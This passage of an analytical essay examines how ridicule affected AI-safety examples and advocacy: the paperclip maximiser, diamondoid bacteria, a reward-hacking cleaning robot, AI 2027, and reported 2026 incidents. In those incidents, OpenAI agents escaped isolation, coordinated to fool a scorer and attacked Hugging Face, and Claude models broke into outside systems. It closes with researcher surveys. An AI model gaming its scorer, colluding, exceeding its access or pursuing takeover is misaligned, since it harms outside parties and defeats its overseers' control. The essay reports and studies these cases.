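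The urge to avoid the film may even have led to a factual mistake. In an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", a *Vox* writer described Paul Christiano's scenario of AI systems that seek influence, and took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano agreed that this was wrong, because he had also meant things like controlling the military, which is more like *Terminator*. He wasn't sure whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's theme or the other way around.

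Some readers told skluug that the people who matter most, engineers and officials, would respond badly to the Terminator comparison. Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper, took skluug's side in *The case for Terminator analogies* on Slow Boring, partly because people like talking about good films.

This is the best evidence that ridicule affected an example, because Piper said she worried about looking ridiculous and the usual objection to the film gets its plot wrong. But skluug was guessing about everyone else's motives. People could also reject the comparison honestly, because they misremembered the film or because it shows a roughly even war that humans might win.

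### Paperclips

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips in the universe. Yudkowsky mentioned it on a transhumanist mailing list in March 2003, and Bostrom presented a paper about it that August. Bostrom must have written the paper some months earlier, so it isn't clear who thought of the example first. According to LessWrong's 2020 entry *Paperclip Maximizer*, paperclips make a good illustration because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example is meant to show that a harmless goal and a competent, well-meaning designer can still lead to disaster.

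A harmless goal, such as making paperclips, is easy to joke about. In the 2016 talk that SneerClub recommended to newcomers, Cegłowski joked that a paperclip maximiser would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. His serious point was that complex minds tend to have complex motives. Bostrom had argued the opposite, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In 2016 neither could point to an advanced AI to settle the question.

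Misunderstanding harmed the paperclip example more than jokes did. Many people took it to be about a paperclip factory that gives its AI careless instructions. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something worse, in which people try to give the AI some other goal but it ends up with one that looks random to them. A tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip happens to satisfy that goal using the fewest resources. Careful instructions would prevent the accident at the factory, but they wouldn't help designers who can't control which goal their system acquires.

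LessWrong's editors later renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer" to make its meaning clearer. One user objected that the two names stand for different ideas. Yudkowsky was also annoyed by critics who said that a superintelligence wouldn't be obsessed with one thing. He said he had used a single goal because it was easier to explain, and that a machine with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous. He compared these critics to 9/11 conspiracy theorists who reject a calculation about burning jet fuel because it leaves out relativity.

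Ridicule is a poor explanation for the change from "paperclips" to "squiggles". The people who wanted the new wording complained that others had misunderstood them, and someone afraid of looking silly would be unlikely to choose the word "squiggle". Paperclips also remain the far better-known example, despite the jokes.

### Diamondoid bacteria

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky described an AI that tricks people into making the parts for microscopic machines. These machines build "diamondoid bacteria", which live on sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He presented this as a minimum, since a mind much smarter than his would presumably think of something better. "Diamondoid" refers to materials structured like diamond, which the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building atom by atom.

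"Diamondoid bacteria" is not an established scientific term, though it sounds like one. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, traced its first appearance online to a tweet from September 2021 and guessed that Yudkowsky had made it up so that the machines would seem more real. titotal is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, and consulted Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham professor, about the experiments. Drexler's method needs a tool that can place single atoms precisely. The chemist Richard Smalley had objected in 2003 that any such tool would have to be very much like an enzyme. titotal reviewed the research since then, found little progress, and doubted that an AI could finish the work quickly.

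One reader objected that slow progress by humans is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. titotal answered that the article examined one proposed weapon and did not claim to refute AI risk as a whole. In a similar argument, a defender of the scenario said the important point was that machines much stronger than living cells are possible, which sets a lower limit on a hostile AI's ability to kill people.

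But a lower limit is useful only if it is achievable. If nobody can build diamond machines quickly, the argument has to rely on another weapon. One alternative is an engineered virus, which the AI spreads in the story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. A virus doesn't kill everyone in the same second, so people might have some time to respond. titotal's critique therefore weakens the claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, but it doesn't refute the general argument.

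titotal thought that inventing scientific-sounding terms was very unwise, and noticed that Yudkowsky seemed to have stopped using this one while titotal was still writing. So the finished article can't have been the reason. Mockery might have been, or earlier criticism, or he may simply have moved on to other examples.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison began as a reply to famous people outside AI research, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In a 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to the dangers they described. He made the same point in his written comments in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

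Ng varied his description of what people shouldn't worry about. In the written version it was "evil superintelligence". At a conference in March 2016 it was "killer robots" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*), and in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2017) it was "evil AI killer robots". All three versions assume malice, which people in AI safety had spent years saying they didn't expect. Ng's serious concern was that talk of evil AI distracted people from the jobs that AI would destroy.

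In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion, readers disagreed about whether Ng was calling the worry ridiculous or only premature when he compared it to overpopulation on Mars. One pointed out that working on Martian overpopulation today would be absurd, so the comparison implies more than bad timing. The comparison also assumes that the problem will develop slowly enough for people to deal with it when it arrives.

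In *Transcript*, a recorded interview for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, Conn (2016) responded to Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. She said that overpopulation is a problem on Earth too, and that solving it here would prevent it on Mars. Her reply pointed to problems that existing machines already had, and it introduced a conversation with Dario Amodei about a paper that took the same approach. Russell later kept the joke in circulation by suggesting a different comparison, in which people were planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there.

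### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that result from poor design. They noted in the introduction that public discussion had concentrated on "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal, and cited Bostrom's book. They thought such scenarios were unnecessary and that relying on them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision, as noted by some critics".

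The critics they cited were Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had reviewed Bostrom's book for an academic journal, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who had published a discussion of it. Both had addressed the book's arguments. The introduction does not mention Ng or jokes by anyone else.

Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They were closer to that community than a reader would guess from the heading. Karnofsky (2016) welcomed the paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety, and called four of its six authors friends and technical advisers. One of the four, Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

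To illustrate their five problems, they invented a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Oversight:** it has to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking someone every time.
- **Exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
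- **Changed surroundings:** it learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh methods in an office.

The robot was as fictional as the paperclip maximiser, but it led to questions that a researcher could work on. To protect the vase, for example, a designer might subtract a penalty *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) for the difference between the room's present and starting states. Amodei and colleagues saw that the robot would then also resist changes made by people. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested testing such ideas in a simple simulated room full of vases, rearranged each time so that the program couldn't memorise the layout.

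"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept some of the alarming material in calmer language. It says that if a person controls a system's reward, the system may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them" to get it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't give ridicule as a reason for any of this, either in its introduction or in its discussion of related work. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and said that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Conn's other guest, that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but wanted problems he could test, because science advances by trying something, seeing what fails and trying again. He also called the robot "a parable".

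Amodei enjoyed the paper's reception. He said reporters had treated it as the work of serious engineers and not as "Terminator robots are going to kill us all". Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly dismissed long-term fears about AI, told one reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." A reporter for MIT Technology Review thought Google was looking for "a middle way" between those fears and the view of researchers who thought the fears were harming the field.

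Ridicule was probably a minor influence at most on the paper's choice of examples, since its authors had a good scientific reason for the choice and credited civil critics for part of it. Krueger sees the paper as part of a campaign for legitimacy, and he may be right, but the introduction would have read much the same if the goal had been testable problems.

Other people soon borrowed the robot or came up with equally ordinary examples. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk at Google, the head of MIRI explained the problem using the example of filling a cauldron. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) includes a cleaning robot that knocks a towel over itself so that it can't see the mess. Critch and Krueger approved of explaining existential risk through smaller problems, but warned that a method that works on today's systems and fails on stronger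 ones could give people a false sense of security.

### Real incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

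The outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a computer security test, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

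Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah had helped to found, looked through its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

At first Anthropic treated this largely as an operational failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it added a fourth incident and changed its explanation. Its researchers now thought the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete the task. They found no sign that the models wanted anything beyond finishing the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*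 (2026) mentions another case in which British government testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

These accounts also have limits. Anthropic was judging its own models. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

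### One claim told in three ways

People in AI safety have long argued that a system given a badly specified goal may do what earns its score instead of what its makers want. They can now illustrate this with an old thought experiment, a household parable or a real event.

| Example | What people want | What earns the score | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, in the popular version | Enough paperclips, and everything else they value | The number of paperclips | Turns everything into paperclips |
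| Cleaning robot | A clean office | Seeing no mess | Switches off its camera |
| OpenAI's agents | Security problems solved as intended | A pass from an automated scorer | Try to fool the scorer, and attack another company to learn how it works |

The paperclip version is the most general. Suppose a machine controls a quantity *T* of resources, turns *x* of them into paperclips and leaves *y* for everything else, so that *x* + *y* = *T*. People value the result at *x* + *wy*, where *w* is much larger than 1 because they already have plenty of paperclips. The machine's score is *x*, so it does best by choosing *x* = *T*. People are then (*w* − 1)*T* worse off than if it had left everything alone. This loss doesn't require any malice, and it grows with the machine's power, from some wasted steel if the machine controls a warehouse to everything if it controls the planet.

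But the calculation assumes that the machine will pursue its score without limit, which is what sceptics doubt. The story also already sounds like a joke, so a critic can dismiss it by repeating it.

A researcher can simulate the cleaning robot, measure the gap between the actual mess and the mess its camera sees, and test whether a remedy works. Hardly anyone laughs at this example. Its drawback is that the worst outcome is a dirty office or a broken vase, so a listener can reasonably answer that someone should fix the robot. The example gives no reason to think that the fault would be harder to fix in a more powerful system. People ridicule that claim, so the example avoids ridicule partly by leaving it out.

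Nobody can call the Hugging Face incident impossible, because it happened. Investigators could check the events against more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the incident is messier evidence than a thought experiment. The agents were taking a test that called for hacking, some of their tasks were broken, and better isolation would have stopped them, so a sceptic can blame careless engineering. The incident also doesn't show what a much more powerful system would do. People in AI safety still need an argument like the paperclip thought experiment to address that, though they can now start it with a real event.

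### *AI 2027*

Some people in the field instead made their examples more dramatic. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three other authors. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, people slow AI development and keep control. In the other, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and later breeds humanlike creatures that are to people what corgis are to wolves.

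Kokotajlo and his co-authors went into such detail because, they said, writing out a complete story made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They compared their work to military war games. Writers of a month-by-month account have to say what happens next, so a missing step is easier to notice than in a vague warning.

Every added detail also makes the whole story less likely to be right. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The authors didn't expect everything in *AI 2027* to happen as written, and some of them thought 2027 was too early even when they published. But someone who wants to mock the scenario can pick out a single detail, such as the corgis or the date in the title. titotal, who had taken the diamondoid bacteria seriously enough to check them, did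 the same for the scenario's forecasting model and published a long critique.

The story's vivid details also attracted readers whom a technical paper would not have reached. In May 2025, three months after his speech in Paris, Vance told an interviewer that he had read the story.

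## Has ridicule made researchers hide what they believe?

Some people in AI safety have told politicians and the public less than they believed, and a few have said they worried about looking ridiculous. This goes further than choosing a milder name, because the audience may never hear about the main fear. But fear of ridicule was seldom the only motive. Since 2023, people in the field have argued fiercely over whether their colleagues' caution is sensible politics or dishonesty.

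### Weirdness points

The best-known argument for restraint is Peter Hurford's *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). Hurford wrote that people take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd opinion makes everything else about a person seem odd too. He therefore advised people with several unusual beliefs to focus on promoting the most important one. Someone who urges her friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance. She will do better if she dresses conventionally and argues for only one of these. Hurford also recommended campaigning for ordinary policies that are almost as good as the radical ones. He suggested that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, might say little about AI risk and leave it to MIRI.

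The idea was not new. Gwern notes in *Weirdness points* that Robin Hanson had told contrarians to pick their battles and conform in most other ways. Hurford admitted that the evidence was not strong. His readers pointed out that the supply of points isn't fixed, since some influential people listen more closely to someone with an unorthodox opinion, and that most people already fear rejection and don't need a reminder. One reader, who had long worried about being disliked for being odd, said that once they learned of the idea, every odd thing they did seemed to make the world worse.

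*Socially optimal weirdness* points out that if everyone followed the advice, each person would think hard about one subject and take the usual position on all the others, so conformity would decide almost every question. As with jeer pressure, people would go along with opinions nobody had persuaded them to hold. In 2022 Hurford wrote that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted. By then he thought effective altruism could withstand being weird, and he wasn't sure whether the post had done more good than harm.

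### The culture war thread

Scott Alexander used similar reasoning when he asked the moderators of the Reddit forum for his blog, Slate Star Codex, to get rid of a thread for arguments about race, gender and politics. The moderators had created the thread to keep those subjects out of the rest of the forum, and it drew thousands of comments a week. Alexander explains his request in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019).

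Alexander's critics said that neo-Nazis and other bigots dominated the thread. In his reader survey, 51% of the thread's users placed themselves left of centre, 7% identified as alt-right and one person as a neo-Nazi. According to Alexander, people posted his real name, told his friends to drop him and offered money for information that would discredit him. Someone pretending to be a patient rang the clinic where he worked and tried to get him fired. A forum devoted to mocking him and the thread's users gained more than 2,000 readers. He had a nervous breakdown. He had also begun to think his blog could help with AI and effective charity, which would be harder "from the center of a harassment campaign".

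Nine moderators and others involved voted 5–4 to remove the thread. One moderator, who didn't take part in the thread, taught at a college and told Alexander he felt his job was unsafe while the forum was associated with it. Aaronson, who had advised Alexander to cut his ties with the thread, thought its removal deprived the mockers of a "golden weapon".

The critics had a better case than Alexander allowed. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had argued with white nationalists in the thread for more than two years and had given up because they outnumbered their opponents and got more upvotes. The commenter thought Alexander's survey was misleading because it gave people who rarely posted the same weight as people who posted constantly.

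Ridicule probably didn't close the thread, though members of the mocking forum "declared victory" when it closed. A call to an employer is much more frightening than a joke, and Alexander doesn't say who made the call or the threats. Several moderators also moved the discussion to a new forum, TheMotte, where the top post had more than 4,200 comments after a week. The thread had little to do with AI, but Alexander gave it up partly to protect his influence on subjects such as AI.

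### Is leaving something out a lie?

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the field of lying. They said that many people they met thought AI progress should stop, but decided that this was politically impossible and publicly asked for something milder so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true. They also thought it was bad strategy, since people who hide a view help keep it outside the Overton window (the range of views that people can voice without losing standing) and make those who do voice it look more extreme.

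Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to hold back more powerful systems until it has adequate safeguards. Leahy and Alfour said that people who privately wanted a halt praised these policies in public. They accused Paul Christiano, whose ideas lay behind the policies, of the "loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He wrote that he often said building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

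Another reader objected that many of the accused did not believe what Leahy and Alfour said they were hiding. He gave his own rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| What governments do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The US president pauses the scaling-up of AI in 2024 | 25% |
| The US creates a good regulator in 2024 that enforces safety standards | 5% |
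| Countries together halt all AI-related progress for ten years or more | 3% |

Someone with these estimates can campaign for a regulator in good faith, because a regulator removes most of the risk and a simple pause doesn't. The reader also pointed out that nobody calls it lying to argue for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better.

But Leahy and Alfour were partly right about the facts. One LessWrong user had talked to a number of people in or near policy jobs while evaluating grants. He thought that many of them argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone make biological weapons, although they were more worried about AI taking over. They chose that argument because it was easier to defend. He didn't call this lying, since people in politics leave out a lot of what they think, but he said it would be a lie to play down the risk of a takeover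 when someone asked about it directly. This distinction is reasonable, but listeners who don't know enough to ask can still be misled.

habryka and OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), gave a more detailed account. Habryka runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture before moving to Washington. Habryka said that for about five years, people working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in telling others to talk less about existential risk and stay out of the media. They feared that the field would "look like clowns". OliviaJ had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously for mentioning the subject, and other staffers had told her that it wouldn't go over well. She was often tempted to mention her fear of extinction only briefly and then talk about terrorists and foreign adversaries. Part of the reason was practical,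 because the idea of an AI takeover takes a long time to explain.

Some of the secrecy had causes other than ridicule. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in a huge fraud in 2022, which gave people a new reason to play down their links to the movement. Leahy and Alfour said that some heads of AI companies privately thought progress should stop but kept quiet because saying so would hurt them in the race with rivals. The field's donors had also long preferred to work through institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that advocates have only recently begun making videos for the public.

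Nearly all of this is testimony about unnamed people, so it can't show how common concealment was. A better test would compare what researchers say anonymously with what they say under their own names, much as Critch and Krueger proposed in *ARCHES*. Alexander explained why testimony alone may understate the problem. When someone complains openly of being afraid to speak, others reply that he is obviously speaking, while people too frightened to complain go unnoticed.

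### The case for courage

Nate Soares argued in mid-2025 that the caution wasn't working. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that people notice when a speaker seems ashamed to believe that AI could kill everyone, and tend to treat the belief as shameful too. He advised speakers to talk about it as an obvious and serious threat, and to mention that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also see a real danger. He thought people could say this plainly and still be polite.

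Soares described a dinner in late 2024 at which he had urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. In reply, the official described much bigger worries, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity, and said this could begin in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged the official. But the official already believed in the danger, so the story doesn't show that blunt speech can persuade a skeptic.

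His other evidence came from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time to read it. People contacted through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Cold emails to celebrities mostly failed, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

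Soares reported these failures openly, which makes his evidence more useful. Still, five out of seven is a result from a tiny sample, and he couldn't compare it with how the same people would have received a milder book. Endorsing a book is also a smaller commitment than voting for a law. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time he wrote, none would do so in public, so it seems that politicians hide their views on AI risk too.

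Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of what they believe. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and they become less willing to state their real objections. Another commenter argued that someone who puts the risk at 25% may fear that a badly planned halt would make things worse, so hedging can accurately reflect what that person believes.

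### The argument over SB 1047

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While the friend and others were drafting it, Soares advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity with extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that. They wrote a milder bill, which the legislature weakened further and passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

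The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as an attack on a normal industry or a gift to its biggest companies. He found this understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would not be satisfied with annual reports. But he conceded that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

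Shlegeris asked who would have switched sides to support a stronger bill, given that AI companies and venture capitalists had already lobbied against the weaker one. Soares answered that he remembered telling the drafters his version was *less* likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate. He added that hindsight might have coloured his memory.

Their disagreement can be put as a calculation. Suppose a modest law is worth *m* and a strong one *M*, and that speaking bluntly lowers the chance of the modest law by *a* and raises the chance of the strong one by *b*. Bluntness is then worthwhile if *bM* is greater than *am*. If the strong law is worth a hundred times as much, bluntness is worthwhile even when it lowers the modest law's chance by 20 percentage points and raises the strong law's by just over 0.2 points. This seems to favour Soares, but it relies on a small probability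 of a huge benefit, the kind of reasoning Karnofsky criticised in 2012. It also assumes that the strong law would work, and nobody has measured *a* or *b*.

Both numbers could also change over time. Soares's friend was surprised by the endorsements for the book, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Shlegeris thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Soares disagreed, because congressional staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. Habryka thought the field could have spoken out at least a year earlier than it did. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken out without the feared backlash before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

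Later events fit Shlegeris's explanation fairly well. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, IAPP reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Such a ban goes further than many of the field's own advocates dared to go in 2023.

### Telling lawmakers about extinction

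ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried the blunt approach on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of them publicly supported a statement that mentioned extinction, though people had told the group that no lawmaker would.

She carefully introduced the idea that AI might kill everyone, beginning with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. She let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, so that the warning came from famous experts instead of a stranger, and she could then explain the reasons step by step. This approach relies on other people's reputations, so it would have been much harder before those experts had spoken out. The lawmakers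 had also agreed to a meeting, and she gives no figures for a milder pitch for comparison.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, published in February 2026, Alfour urged policy groups to stop talking about the Overton window and make sure their staff mention extinction to politicians. One reader replied that briefings and signatures were poor evidence of success, and asked how many of these politicians had made AI takeover one of their main issues. The objection is fair if the aim is to change the law, but the signatures do disprove the prediction that no lawmaker would sign such a statement.

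The general public may respond differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that ControlAI did well with parliamentarians but argues that talk of extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as advocates talked more about existential risk. The warnings may not have caused the fall, since people also got used to using AI every day.

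Milder messages have failed too. A commenter on Soares's post had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, hoping to recruit people through other complaints about AI and win them over to the extinction argument later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody joined. The commenter now thinks the threat of extinction should be central to everything the campaign does.

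### Too calm to be believed

People can also state their belief openly in a tone that makes it hard to take seriously. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, gives two examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within ten years. To Wennerberg, this sounded like "a fun little factoid". In a long post, Shlegeris gave a chance of maybe 20% that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year, for instance by killing or enslaving people. Wennerberg thought the post buried this estimate among dry qualifications.

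Neither man was hiding anything. Wennerberg accepts that they mean what they say but complains that they don't sound like it. He writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he thought humanity had a 10–50% chance of dying out next year. He contrasts the two men with Stop AI, whose members have been arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Outsiders may think these protesters are mad, but nobody doubts their sincerity.

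Wennerberg's evidence is mostly his own reaction, along with an audience's laughter when he asked about existential risk activists at a left-wing technology critic's book talk. He also doesn't show that Stop AI persuades more people. A frantic speaker can sound sincere without sounding right, and is easy to mock as hysterical. A surgeon can calmly describe a dangerous operation without anyone concluding that she doubts the danger. But her patients already know that surgery is risky, while most people who hear about AI extinction are still deciding whether the speaker is serious.

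He blames the calm on a community that prizes measured, rational thought, and he doesn't mention fear of ridicule. He also suspects that some of these people secretly enjoy the drama of the apocalypse. As evidence, he cites a hopeful scenario by the *AI 2027* team in which people hold an "End Of The World Party" before superintelligence arrives. This guess about their feelings would be hard to test.

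Others had noticed the same mismatch. One reader of Soares's post complained that *AI 2027* described AI killing almost everyone, but that its team often used milder phrases when discussing it, such as that AI could "move against humans". In 2023 OliviaJ observed that people working on AI policy usually talked about balancing innovation and safety, and didn't sound like people who thought everyone might die. She wanted them to let their worry show, but knew they might hesitate because sounding grave sometimes gets a speaker "laughed out of rooms".

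## Has mockery cost the field credibility with scientists, the public and governments?

People in AI safety who softened their warnings feared that listeners would otherwise stop taking them seriously. Anonymous surveys can roughly test that fear, because respondents don't risk ridicule for their answers. By 2026 most Americans and a large share of AI researchers took the danger seriously, although the mockery had also grown louder.

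### Scientists

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explains that some people were worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Just under a third of the experts answered, and on average they saw about a one in three chance that superintelligent AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Refusals like his are a problem for every survey on this subject, because people who find a question laughable are less likely to answer it.

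Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since run four larger surveys. She and her colleagues write to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median of 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Median of 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median of 5% on the main wording; 38–51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
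| 2024 | 1,580 | Over half gave at least 10% |

The 2023 survey is the best documented. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and six others wrote four versions of a question about extinction and gave each participant two. In one version, participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused this version, the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

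The mean (16.2%) is much higher than the median (5%) because researchers disagreed widely. Half of them gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least about 27%. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

Some of the profession's most famous members sounded much more dismissive than the researchers surveyed. In 2015 Ng compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars, a year before the median respondent to Grace's first survey put the risk at one in twenty. In the spring of 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the rhetoric of "AI doomers" ridiculous, dangerous and unethical. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* approvingly quotes his comparison of their beliefs to an apocalyptic religion. That June the cognitive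 scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said that the existential threat might be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). Around October, when Grace's team ran its third survey, Ng said that fear of extinction had led to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI work. Anyone who judged scientific opinion by these statements would have badly underestimated how many researchers saw a real risk.

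The surveys by Grace's team had low response rates (about 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023), and the people who replied may have been unusually worried. But even if everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the risk was negligible, the worried researchers would be a small minority that is still too large to dismiss as a few cranks. About 6% of all the researchers invited (15% × 38%) would have put the risk at 10% or more, even on the least alarming of the four questions.

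Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking people to put a number on the risk of extinction promotes the idea, and pointed to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism. A rival survey from University College London avoided the problem by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, present the survey as a test of whether the public debate reflects researchers' opinions. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary for Responsible AI UK, the team said existential risk was not researchers' main concern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the team questioned 4,260 researchers in summer 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks.

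These results are compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can name misinformation as her biggest worry and still, when asked, put the chance of extinction at 5%. The London survey is better evidence of what researchers think about most, but Grace's is better evidence of whether they find the danger absurd, and most of them apparently don't.

Opinion may also have moved since 2023, though the evidence is thinner. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports the 2024 result in the table and adds that 72% of those researchers wanted AI safety research to get a higher priority. The share who gave at least 10% looks like an increase, but with one wording of the question it had already reached 51% the year before. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of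 the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

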